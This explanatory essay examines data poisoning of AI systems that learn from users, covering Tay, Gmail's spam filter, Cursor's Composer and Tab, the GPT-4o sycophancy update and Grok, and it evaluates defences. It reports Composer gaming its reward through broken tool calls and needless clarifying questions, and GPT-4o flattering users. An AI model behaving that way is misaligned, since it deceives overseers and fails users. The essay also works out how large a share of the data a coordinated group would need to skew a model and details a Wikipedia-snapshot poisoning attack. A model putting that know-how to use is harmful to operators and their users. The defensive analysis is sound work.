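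Another notorious tweet did not require any learning either. Tay could circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and when a user sent it a picture of Hitler, it added "swag alert". Stephen Merity, a machine learning researcher, noted in *TayAndYou* (2016) that this function chose its captions from a small number of phrases. A user could keep sending pictures until one got an embarrassing caption.

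### Merity's case that Tay was toxic before release

Merity went further and argued that Tay's training data were already poisonous when Microsoft released the chatbot. He showed that a witty reply that had attracted attention was identical to one somebody had posted a month earlier. He wrote that most of Tay's famous replies, clever or offensive, were probably near-exact copies of older text, and that it was "entirely possible" that Tay had done no online learning at all.

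If one of Tay's tweets matches a reply that existed a month before the launch, Tay cannot have learned it from trolls afterward. But the example Merity displayed was witty rather than abusive, and he did not report how many tweets he had checked. Tay could also have copied some replies and learned others. His argument is good evidence that Tay reproduced old text, but weaker evidence that most of the abuse came from that text.

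It is also unclear how Tay would have copied the text. Merity guessed that it used a recurrent neural network, which writes a reply one word at a time and can reproduce its training examples if it has fitted them too closely. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, wrote that it was "a search engine" and not AI. Nobody has verified this. Even if Tay was a search engine, users could have added material to whatever it searched without changing a model's parameters.

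### The evidence that Tay reused what users taught it

Several reporters at the time believed that Tay had passed on abuse to other people. BuzzFeed News wrote that users had fed Tay hateful language until it "began to regurgitate them on her own". Walker reached the same conclusion from London's remark about Tay getting smarter. The remark does not establish this, because London said Tay would get better at how it "can speak to you", and a chatbot can do that using only each person's own messages.

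Tay also posted some offensive tweets without the repeat command. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the nastiest were copies users had requested, but that some of the stranger ones were unprompted. In the best-known example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism".

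People have used this tweet as evidence for opposite explanations. A later article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, cites it as an example of language that Tay had absorbed from trolls and then repeated unprompted. Thomas thought it was the kind of sentence a program often produces when it combines related words from a large body of text. Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism appear together in plenty of writing from before March 2016, so the tweet fits either explanation.

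Thomas at first believed that the repeated phrases entered Tay's language system and could be used in later conversations. He withdrew the claim the same day, after searching for examples and finding none. He also warned that many screenshots in news articles came from the trolls themselves, who could crop out the command that had produced a tweet. Microsoft's deletions made this harder to check.

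Showing that Tay reused what people taught it would require finding a distinctive phrase that first appeared in a user's message after the launch and later appeared, without a command, in a reply to someone else. None of these accounts documents such a case, but that is only weak evidence against reuse, because people could search only a fraction of the tweets before they disappeared, and Tay might have reworded what it learned.

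There is even less evidence that Tay's parameters changed during those 16 hours. In *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) state as fact that the system added every new conversation to a database and that the model then trained on it. They cite an article in a communication journal, not a technical description from Microsoft. They also write that Tay learned the phrases it repeated on command, a claim Thomas had withdrawn four years earlier.

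Rivas and colleagues present a table of four tweets that seem to show Tay's decline, from calling humans "super cool" to praising Hitler. They write that Tay went from the first tweet to saying it hated everybody "in minutes", but their timestamps for those two tweets are more than 12 hours apart. The tweets were also replies to different people, and the table omits the messages Tay was replying to. These four tweets, out of 96,000, could show a decline or could only reflect differences in the prompts.

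### Two chatbots whose makers could check

The makers of two smaller chatbots could see what their users had sent, and they give clearer accounts. In 2014, Anthony Garvan released *Bot or Not?*, a game in which players guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. The bot learned from its earlier conversations. In a Washington Post article that NDTV republished, Garvan describes testing the bot after the game had become popular on Reddit and the excitement had died down. He typed a greeting, and the bot answered with a racial slur.

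Garvan read comments about the game and found that some players had worked out that the bot would eventually reuse their phrases. "A handful of people spammed the bot with tons of racist messages", he wrote. He removed the slurs and changed the game to mildly tease anyone who tried to put them back, which at least partly solved the problem.

This is much better evidence of reuse than anything known about Tay. Garvan, who built the bot, explained how it worked, and he got the slur in reply to a harmless greeting. A few people had supplied material that reached someone outside their group. But Garvan gave no figures for their share of the messages and did not say whether the bot favoured recent ones. The bot was still using their phrases after most players had left. A very long memory could explain this, but so could a short window measured in messages, because with few new players, few new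 messages would have displaced the old phrases.

Thomas quotes a similar story from a programmer on the Hacker News forum whose chatbot became "casually racist" within a day or two. The programmer searched the logs and traced the problem to a single user. The programmer kept the bot's data and left it running among other people. Several months later, it was much less racist but still made an occasional racist remark.

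Dilution could explain that recovery. Suppose the hostile user wrote a fifth of the messages in the first two days and then stopped, while everyone else kept writing at the same rate for 100 days. If all messages counted equally, the user's share would fall to about 0.5%, enough for a rare offensive remark. With a 30-day sliding window, it would fall to zero, and any later racism would have to come from someone else or from older training data. The story, which rests on one anonymous comment, therefore fits equal weighting at least as well as rapid forgetting.

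### How Tay became a standard example of poisoning

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs *ATLAS* (2020), one of the main catalogues of known attacks on AI systems. The catalogue's entry "Tay Poisoning" dates from October 2020.

An early version appears in the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which later became ATLAS. It attributes the attack to "average users of Twitter" who exploited Tay's use of its conversations as training data. Its only sources are Lee's post and the IEEE Spectrum article.

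MITRE's current entry names 4chan users as the attackers and gives a more detailed sequence. According to the entry, they used the repeat command to skew Tay's dataset towards offensive language, Tay's algorithms learned from that dataset, and Tay then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users. The repeat command is the best-documented part of this story, and the change in the model is the least documented. The entry gives no example of a phrase that went through all these steps.

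The catalogue entry on Tay now has four references. Two are the original sources, and the others are entries in two more catalogues, the AI Incident Database and AVID. The AI Incident Database entry is a collection of press articles, most of them from the week of the incident. The three catalogues largely repeat or point to the same few accounts, so Tay's presence in all three does not show that three organisations investigated it.

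MITRE lists Microsoft as the party that reported the incident, so the entry may include information that Microsoft never published. If so, the entry would be stronger evidence than its references suggest, but outsiders cannot check this.

### Fast corruption without recency weighting

Whatever the mechanism, anyone with a Twitter account could make Tay publish text under Microsoft's name, and instructions for doing so spread within five minutes of the discovery. Microsoft had prepared some protections, including the filters Lee mentioned and fixed replies on some controversial subjects, but the repeat command got around them. A company could have the same problem with a model that never learns from its users.

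Even if Tay did reuse what people taught it, the speed of the change would not show how it weighted old and new data. Suppose a chatbot answers each question with a randomly chosen stored reply on the same subject. It has ten million replies, 50 of them on one subject, and a group adds 200 abusive replies on that subject. The group then supplies 80% of the answers on that subject, although every reply counts equally and the group's share of the whole store is 0.002%. If new replies counted ten times as much as old ones, the figure would be about 98%. Nobody could tell 80% from 98% using a few dozen screenshots that people had chosen because they were shocking.

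A complete log might show whether Tay learned from a short window of recent messages or weighted all messages equally, since it would record when each phrase arrived and how often Tay used it afterwards. The most useful entries would be from after the abuse stopped, when a system with a short window would soon have dropped the phrases and one with equal weighting would have kept them. Microsoft shut Tay down while the abuse was still going on, so the log would have no such entries.

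## Deployed systems that learn from their users, from spam filters to coding assistants

Microsoft has never explained how Tay learned, but other companies have described how their products learn from users. None of them gives enough figures to calculate an effective window.

| System | What users supply | Time before it changes the model | Weight of recent data | Reported attempts by a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
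| Gmail's spam filter | Reports that a message is or isn't spam | Not public | Not public | At least four in the winter of 2017–18 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Thumbs up or down | Until the next update, often months | Not public | None |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | Each update uses only fresh data; step size not public | None |
| Cursor Composer | Reactions to the model's work | About 5 hours | Almost all data in each update are fresh; step size not public | None |
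| Grok on X, July 2025 | Posts that Grok reads | No change to the model, according to its maker | Not applicable | No organised group named |

### False reports to Gmail

Gmail users can report the spam filter's mistakes, and so can spammers. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam". They hoped to shift the boundary the classifier had learned between spam and ordinary email. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

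This is strong evidence that coordinated groups try to retrain deployed models, because Google could see the reports itself, but it is not evidence that they succeed. Bursztein did not say whether any of the four attempts changed the filter, how many accounts took part or how often Google retrained the classifier. Repeated attempts could mean that the earlier ones failed, that their effects wore off, or that different groups were trying the same thing.

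False reports may have disproportionate influence even if they are a small share of all the reports Gmail receives. Most people rarely look in their spam folder, so a campaign that the filter already blocks probably attracts few honest reports. If 100 honest recipients report on such a campaign and the spammers send 900 false reports, 90% of the reports about it are false. However, Bursztein described Gmail's filter as a combination of a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and some techniques he kept secret, so skewing one part would not necessarily get spam delivered.

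Word to the Wise's *Gmail, machine learning, filters* (2019) discusses a later Google article about "ridding Gmail of 100 million more spam messages" with its machine learning software. That figure counts extra spam blocked, so it doesn't show what happened when people tried to skew the filter.

Groups also abuse feedback for reasons other than money. Bursztein described how 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the ranking of CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. He advised designers to assume that someone will use any feedback mechanism against legitimate users.

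### Ordinary ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's best-known problem with user feedback arose without an attack. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

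OpenAI trained GPT-4o in separate updates rather than continuously from its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in the year after the model's launch. For each, OpenAI used several reward signals, which scored the model's answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

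A small calculation shows how this can happen without any change in what users do. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1−w, the candid answer leads by

(1−w) − 2w = 1 − 3w.

If the ratings have a weight of 20%, the candid answer scores 0.4 points higher than the flattering one, and training reinforces it. At 40% it scores 0.2 points lower, so training reinforces flattery instead. OpenAI has not published its weights or said that it combines the signals by simple addition.

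The new signal may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment.

Neither of OpenAI's two reports on GPT‑4o's sycophancy mentions a coordinated group. The company gave too much weight to ordinary feedback, and it isn't clear that recency bias was involved. In the first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It was contrasting users' immediate reactions with their satisfaction over time, not new ratings with old ones, so a company could have the same problem even if it weighted ten years of ratings equally.

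OpenAI's release tests missed the updated model's sycophancy partly because one of them relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. The company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and these users seemed to like it. Automated behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway.

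By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI still had that version, it did not have to train the unwanted behavior out of the newer one.

When an operator gives user ratings more weight, a coordinated group's ratings also gain weight. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 100 of them rated an answer each week, a group would have needed about 50,000 ratings a week to supply 1% of the total.

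### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor has described two much faster loops. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. It used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's actions more likely if they earn a high reward and less likely if they earn a low one.

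In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1−p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to show suggestions that programmers will accept more than a quarter of the time and to withhold the rest. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

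The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before and rejected fewer.

Cursor updates its model this often more because of how the training method works than because the model has to keep up with a changing world. The method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own behaviour. After an update, the old data come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

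Each update to Cursor's model uses only about two hours of data, but older interactions still affect the model through the parameters they changed. How long those effects last depends on the step size, which Cursor has not published.

The simplified reward can be used to calculate how often a group would need to see a suggestion to change whether the model shows it. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain suggestion 10% of the time, so training discourages it. If a group sees a fraction s of the suggestion's appearances and always accepts it, the overall acceptance rate is 0.1(1−s) + s, which exceeds the 25% threshold once s is more than one sixth. If honest programmers accept a suggestion 40% of the time, a group that always rejected it would need a share of more than 37.5% to make the model withhold it.

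Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million per cycle. Few groups could supply a sixth of that. But a group targeting one rarely used programming library would need only a sixth of the suggestions about that library, perhaps a few dozen. A few dozen examples among millions would hardly move the parameters in one update, so the group would probably have to continue for many cycles. As with attacks through chatbot ratings, the group would also be limited to rewarding suggestions that the model already shows.

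### A new Composer model every five hours

Composer, Cursor's model for larger tasks, reads and edits files, runs commands and answers questions about code. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. Cursor therefore added a training loop in which the model learns from real users.

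Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. The editor records how users respond, usually within an hour of an edit, and Cursor converts the responses into rewards that the training procedure uses to adjust the model. Because the cycle is so short, all or almost all of the data come from the version being trained.

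Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These improvements are useful but modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles they took.

Cursor describes two cases in which training taught Composer to exploit the reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any interaction with an invalid command. Because a discarded interaction could not earn a negative reward, the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those interactions and counting them as failures.

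The second case was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by making none. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky changes. Some of these questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking more, and the model's rate of editing fell. Cursor discovered the trend by monitoring the model in use, then changed the reward.

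Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch than simulations do, because people who are trying to get work done notice when a model stops helping. They add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model. That condition failed in the GPT-4o update, when users gave good ratings to a model that served them badly. A coordinated group weakens the argument further, because its members are also users and may want what everyone else would reject.

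### What the release tests measure

Before releasing a new version, Cursor checks whether it has become significantly worse at any tasks. One of the tests is CursorBench, described in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its tasks come from real coding sessions by the company's own engineers. The requests are short (a median of 390 characters), but the solutions are long (a median of 181 changed lines). Cursor also tests behaviour separately, such as whether the model follows instructions, handles interruptions and leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question.

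These tests should catch an update that makes Composer worse at programming in general. They are less likely to catch a change that appears only with an unusual library or phrase, unless one of the tasks includes it. In the experiments on language models, several attacks left general test scores almost unchanged.

Frequent releases can also let a model gradually get worse if each version only has to be about as good as the one before it. Suppose a test cannot detect a drop of 0.5%. At one release every five hours, a model could get worse by that amount 33 times in a week and end up 15% worse without ever failing the test. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline. Jackson and colleagues write that a new version could be worse than "the previous one", but they do not say whether Cursor also compares it with older versions.

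A test can also lose its value if its answers enter the training data. The Composer 2 report says CursorBench avoids this problem because its tasks do not come from public code. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that the company had accidentally trained a later model on an old copy of its own code, which gave that model an advantage of unknown size on the benchmark.

### What share a group would need

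Jackson and colleagues write that the rewards are noisy and that Composer needs large batches to make progress. A large batch gives any one user little influence, but it does not by itself stop a coordinated group.

Larger batches of responses reduce random noise, but not the effect of a coordinated group that supplies a fixed share of them. Suppose users' responses to some behaviour are equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average will typically differ from zero by about 0.01 through chance alone with 10,000 responses, and by about 0.003 with 100,000. If a group that supplies 1% of the responses always gives +1, the expected average rises by 0.01 in both cases. That is about the same size as the noise in the smaller batch, but about three times the noise in the larger one.

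The number of interactions needed for a 1% share depends on their length. Cursor says only that a batch contains billions of tokens, so the following table is based on an assumed total of two billion, including the group's own tokens.

| Tokens per interaction | Interactions per cycle | Interactions needed for a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

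The last row is plausible for long tasks, since Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions training sessions of hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the middle row, 100 accounts would each have to complete ten interactions in five hours, which is easy for automated accounts but demanding for human volunteers. A 1% share would be 20 million tokens, which would cost between $10 and $50 at Composer 2.5's standard price, so the cost would deter few groups.

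These figures measure only the group's share of the data, not what the group could make the model do. A group with a 1% share would rarely outweigh honest users on a common behaviour.

Only some Cursor users contribute to this training. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts, code and editing actions from users who turn off Privacy Mode, but it promises never to train on the code of users who have the mode on. A coordinated group can turn it off, and each honest user who keeps it on increases the group's share of the training data. If half of all honest use were private, a group responsible for 1% of total use would supply about 2% of the training data.

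Jackson and colleagues do not disclose the exact batch size, the step size, how Cursor combines different signs of satisfaction into a reward, or whether the company limits how much one account can contribute. Such a limit could make the calculation for 100 accounts irrelevant, but it might do little if the group could easily open more. Without these details, outsiders cannot estimate how vulnerable the loop was.

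### Grok and the posts it was reading

A chatbot's behaviour can change quickly for reasons other than training. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies to users, which invited comparison with Tay.

xAI gave a different explanation. In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed an update to software that prepared Grok's input, and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". For 16 hours, old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* dates the update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July.

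The old code added instructions that xAI had meant to retire. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists several, including one to understand the tone and context of a post and another describing Grok as not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". A model with these instructions could continue a thread full of extremist posts in the same style.

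If xAI is right, recent posts influenced Grok only through its context window, not through training. Removing the old code would then fix the problem immediately, whereas a model that had learned from the posts would need further training or a return to an earlier version.

In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) notes that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that Grok's training probably contributed too. This is compatible with xAI's statement about what had changed on 7 July, because the model's parameters could have stayed the same and still determined how it responded to its new instructions.

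Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Some users may well have provoked it on purpose, but these accounts of the incident do not identify an organised group. xAI could test its explanation by running the same model on the same threads with and without the old instructions, but it has not published such a test.

### Learning assistants at the end of 2026

It is unclear whether Composer's five-hour loop is still running. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 describes training on synthetic tasks but does not mention the loop, and neither does the announcement of Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor's product had been renamed Grok Build by the end of November.

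These models still learn from user data, but possibly less often. Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it showing how programmers work with AI agents. The 20 million tokens that made up 1% of the hypothetical five-hour batch would be only 0.002% of one trillion. This dilution would protect a model that simply averaged its data, but it would protect less well against a backdoor with a rare trigger. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of examples needed to plant such a backdoor hardly grew with the size of the training set.

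Other companies also train on feedback from their products. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf coding tool, writes that production feedback "directly drives iterations on the training runs". In its example, engineers noticed that the model lacked useful tools for searching code, added them and trained it again. Because people decided what to change, this loop is slower and less automatic than Composer's.

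The evidence about Grok is weaker. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a shop's blog, reports that Musk confirmed weekly upgrades in March 2026 and asked users for feedback. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which xAI releases a version, collects feedback, improves the model and tests it. Neither account shows that the feedback changed the model's parameters automatically. Engineers could produce weekly upgrades by rewriting instructions or fixing faults users reported.

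Other assistants adapt to each user through stored memory instead of training. ChatGPT stores details about its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code saves notes on their preferences and feedback, according to Hornstein in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*.

None of these accounts, which run to December 2026, reports a coordinated attack on the training of a continually learning assistant. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Only the operator can see who supplied which feedback, and it has little reason to publish an attack that might embarrass it or encourage others to try. Even Google disclosed the attempts on Gmail without giving their results. A successful attack on a narrow subject might also look like an ordinary mistake by the model. If each attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that none of five attacks did.

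The lack of reports is somewhat better evidence against crude attacks that affect everyone. Programmers would soon complain if Composer inserted abuse into their code, much as Twitter users noticed Tay's posts. But fast loops of this kind have been public knowledge only since 2025, and how spammers could profit from corrupting a spam filter is much more obvious than how they could profit from corrupting a coding assistant.

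## Defences that limit how much any short period can count

A coordinated group gains most from recency weighting when it sends its data within a short time. An operator can reduce that advantage by limiting how much any short period counts in training, even without knowing that the group exists. But real changes also appear first in recent data, so most of these methods make a model slower to learn about them.

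### Longer windows and smaller steps

The simplest defence is to lengthen the window or shrink the step size. In a running average with step size η, a group must supply 69 consecutive points to gain half the weight when η is 0.01, and 693 when η is 0.001. But with the smaller step size, it also takes 693 points from honest users to move the average halfway towards a real change, because the rule weights their data in the same way.

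Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *TiC-LM*, using language models with 3 billion parameters. They trained the models on 114 monthly snapshots of the web, one after another, from May 2013 to July 2024, and compared each version with a model trained on all the months at once. The table shows how much worse the continually trained models predicted web text, as a difference in log-perplexity. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.082 means perplexity is about 8.5% higher.

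| Training method | Text from earlier months | Text from the current month |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New data only, with a learning rate that peaks lower each month | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Half new data, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Penalty on changing important parameters (EWC) | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Penalty on changing the model's outputs (LwF) | 0.082 | −0.011 |

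Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting by about 30% and made the models slightly worse on current text. Nobody attacked these models, so the results show only how far new text displaces old text. A defence also needs to prevent new backdoors, which a model can pick up without forgetting anything. The fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues suggest that a lower learning rate protects only weakly against them.

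### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old data into each update. *When to Review* (2026) describes it as splitting each training batch between examples from the old collection and examples from the new one. Without replay, the whole batch is new. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, reports that developers use replay widely and that it often works well against catastrophic forgetting.

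Let ρ be the fraction of each batch that comes from old data. If a group supplies a share s of the new data, it supplies (1−ρ)s of the batch. If ρ is one half, even a group that controls all the new data can move a running average at most halfway to its target, however long it continues. A longer window doesn't set such a limit, because a persistent group eventually fills it.

The limit holds only if the old collection is clean and never changes. But with a fixed collection, a real change can also move the average only halfway, so operators usually add newer data, which can include the group's. In the table's half-and-half method, the old half comes in equal parts from all earlier months. A group that controlled all the data in month 101 would supply 50% of that month's training text and about 0.5% of the next month's. Its share would then shrink slowly but never reach zero.

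*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns of the same problem in a detector that replays stored examples of network traffic. An attacker needs to corrupt the store only once to affect every later update. The attacker in that study could relabel stored examples, whereas ordinary users can only send data that the system might store.

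Replay had by far the largest effect on forgetting in the web-text experiment. Combined with the falling learning rate, it roughly matched a series of models that Li and colleagues retrained from scratch about every two years, with 62% less computation. But replay made the models worse on subjects that change quickly. On the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, the half-and-half method raised the current-version score (lower is better) from −0.002 to 0.032, and using equal amounts of text from every month raised it to 0.119. Much of the replayed text was older than the library. On NumPy, a much older library, the half-and-half method improved the score from 0.070 to 0.038.

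### Penalties for moving away from a trusted model

An operator can also penalise a model for moving away from a reference model. Training then minimises the error on the new data plus λ times a measure of the distance between the two models. In the one-parameter case, let the new data all have the value x and let the reference parameter be w₀. Training minimises

½(w − x)² + (λ/2)(w − w₀)²,

which is smallest at w = (x + λw₀)/(1+λ). With λ = 1, the parameter stops halfway between the reference and the new data.

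If the operator never changes the reference, the penalty limits the total distance that any amount of new data can move the model. If the reference is always the previous version, the penalty limits only the distance per update. Each update then covers 1/(1+λ) of the remaining distance, which is exponential forgetting with η = 1/(1+λ). With λ = 9, seven updates on the group's data move the model just over halfway.

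EWC and LwF, the two penalties in the table above, both use the model's previous version as the reference. LwF made almost no difference to forgetting on general web text, while EWC reduced it by about a third but made the models worse on current text.

These two penalties also did badly in a direct test with corrupted data. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) used them to train image classifiers on a sequence of tasks, and corrupted one task's images with standard distortions such as blur. This attack requires no access to the model or to any other task's data. It made the classifiers worse at the tasks before and after the corrupted one. When the researchers trained a classifier on all the tasks at once and corrupted the same images, its performance on the other classes did not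 suffer.

Better tuning of the penalty cannot fully solve this problem. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) proves that if an attacker can shift the data in a constant fraction of tasks, there are cases in which no penalty on the squared distance from the previous model guarantees convergence to the right answer, even if the penalty weights some directions more heavily than others. The shifted data look statistically the same as a legitimate change, so a penalty strong enough to block them also blocks what the model should learn. Hu and Duan could guarantee convergence if the attacker poisoned only a fixed number of tasks, but that required a test to detect and reject those tasks.

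A fixed reference model did better in experiments by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), reported in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow subject to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers and compared two defences. One penalised changes in the model's output probabilities relative to the original model, and the other mixed in ordinary, harmless question-and-answer examples equal to 5% of the harmful data.

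The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to general questions, followed by the percentage on the subject of the training data.

| Subject of the harmful data | No defence | 5% ordinary data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.6 / 51.7 | 0.4 / 25.7 |
| Law | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 2.2 / 8.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 / 51.7 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.6 / 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.4 / 17.2 | 2.0 / 6.6 |

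Mixing in ordinary data removed most of the harm on general questions but almost none of it on questions about the subject of the training data. Kaczér and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want customers to be able to train models for unusual purposes. It is a weakness for a service facing a coordinated group, since the group may care about only one subject. The result is consistent with the backdoor experiments, in which clean data helped mainly when they contradicted the poisoned data.

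The penalty reduced the harm in both places, but it could also prevent the model from learning from legitimate data. After training on a deliberately extreme task, algebra problems in which the symbols had swapped meanings, the model solved 30% to 38% of the problems without the penalty and at most 1% with it. On questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer at all, the penalty did no harm.

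These tests were harsher than most attacks on a live service, because nearly all the training data were harmful. They also covered only one round of training. If a service kept the same reference for years, staying close to it would increasingly conflict with keeping up with users.

### Waiting before using new data

Delaying training reduces a group's weight only if somebody uses the time to find and remove bad data. If a service trains on every rating a week late, a burst of ratings has the same effect a week later.

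*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker can get false text into the regular Wikipedia snapshots that many developers use as training data, even if an editor soon removes it from the live site. Each snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so the attacker can usually work out to within about half an hour when a given article will be copied, and vandalise it just before then. The paper estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way if nothing else, such as a limit on edits, prevented it.

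The paper proposes that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a time and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Extending the correction period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. This estimate comes from 18 months of edit history rather than a trial. The estimate would be too optimistic for rarely read articles, for languages with few editors, and for changes that look correct to a human reader.

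Chatbot ratings have no volunteer editors to check them, so an operator would have to. Delaying the use of ratings also conflicts with training methods that need fresh data. Composer's five-hour loop learns from the current version's behaviour, and after a one-day delay the data would come from a version nearly five releases old.

### Measuring an attack by time

Researchers usually rate a defence by the number of poisoned examples it can withstand. This is not very useful if a group can open more accounts and send ten times as many. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proposed measuring attacks by time instead. An attack's earliness is the time from its start to the moment someone uses the model. Its duration is the time between its first and last poisoned data points.

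Suppose a group sends false ratings from 1 to 3 November, and the operator releases a model on 1 December. The attack has an earliness of 30 days and a duration of two days, whether the group sent 500 ratings or five million. If the group had also sent one false rating on 1 January, the earliness would be eleven months.

Wang and Feizi assume that every data point has a timestamp and that attackers cannot forge it. An attacker who decides today to poison a model may be able to buy a million accounts, but cannot use them to add data with last year's timestamp.

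The temporal aggregation defence divides the training data by date, for example into months, and trains a separate model on each period. To answer a question, the system runs the latest k models and returns the answer with the most votes. A burst of coordinated input within one period can therefore change only one vote, however large the burst is.

The method also dilutes small bursts. The group in the earlier example, which supplied a third of one day's data, would supply only 1.6% of the data for a 30-day month and might fail to change even that month's vote.

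### Counting the votes

Take 24 monthly models, of which 20 vote for the right answer and four for a single wrong one. Suppose an attacker gains complete control of the latest m months, and all of those months had voted correctly. Each captured month takes one vote from the right answer and gives one to its rival, so the right answer still wins as long as

20 − m > 4 + m,

which means that m must be less than 8. With seven captured months, the vote is 13 to 11. With eight it is tied at 12, and the result depends on how the system breaks ties. The guarantee therefore covers any attack that began within the latest seven months.

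If some of the captured months had already voted for the wrong answer, the attacker gains nothing from them. Suppose all four wrong votes came from the latest four months. Capturing those months leaves the attacker with the same four votes, so they must take eight more from older months to force a tie. The right answer therefore still wins if the attacker captures only the latest 11 months.

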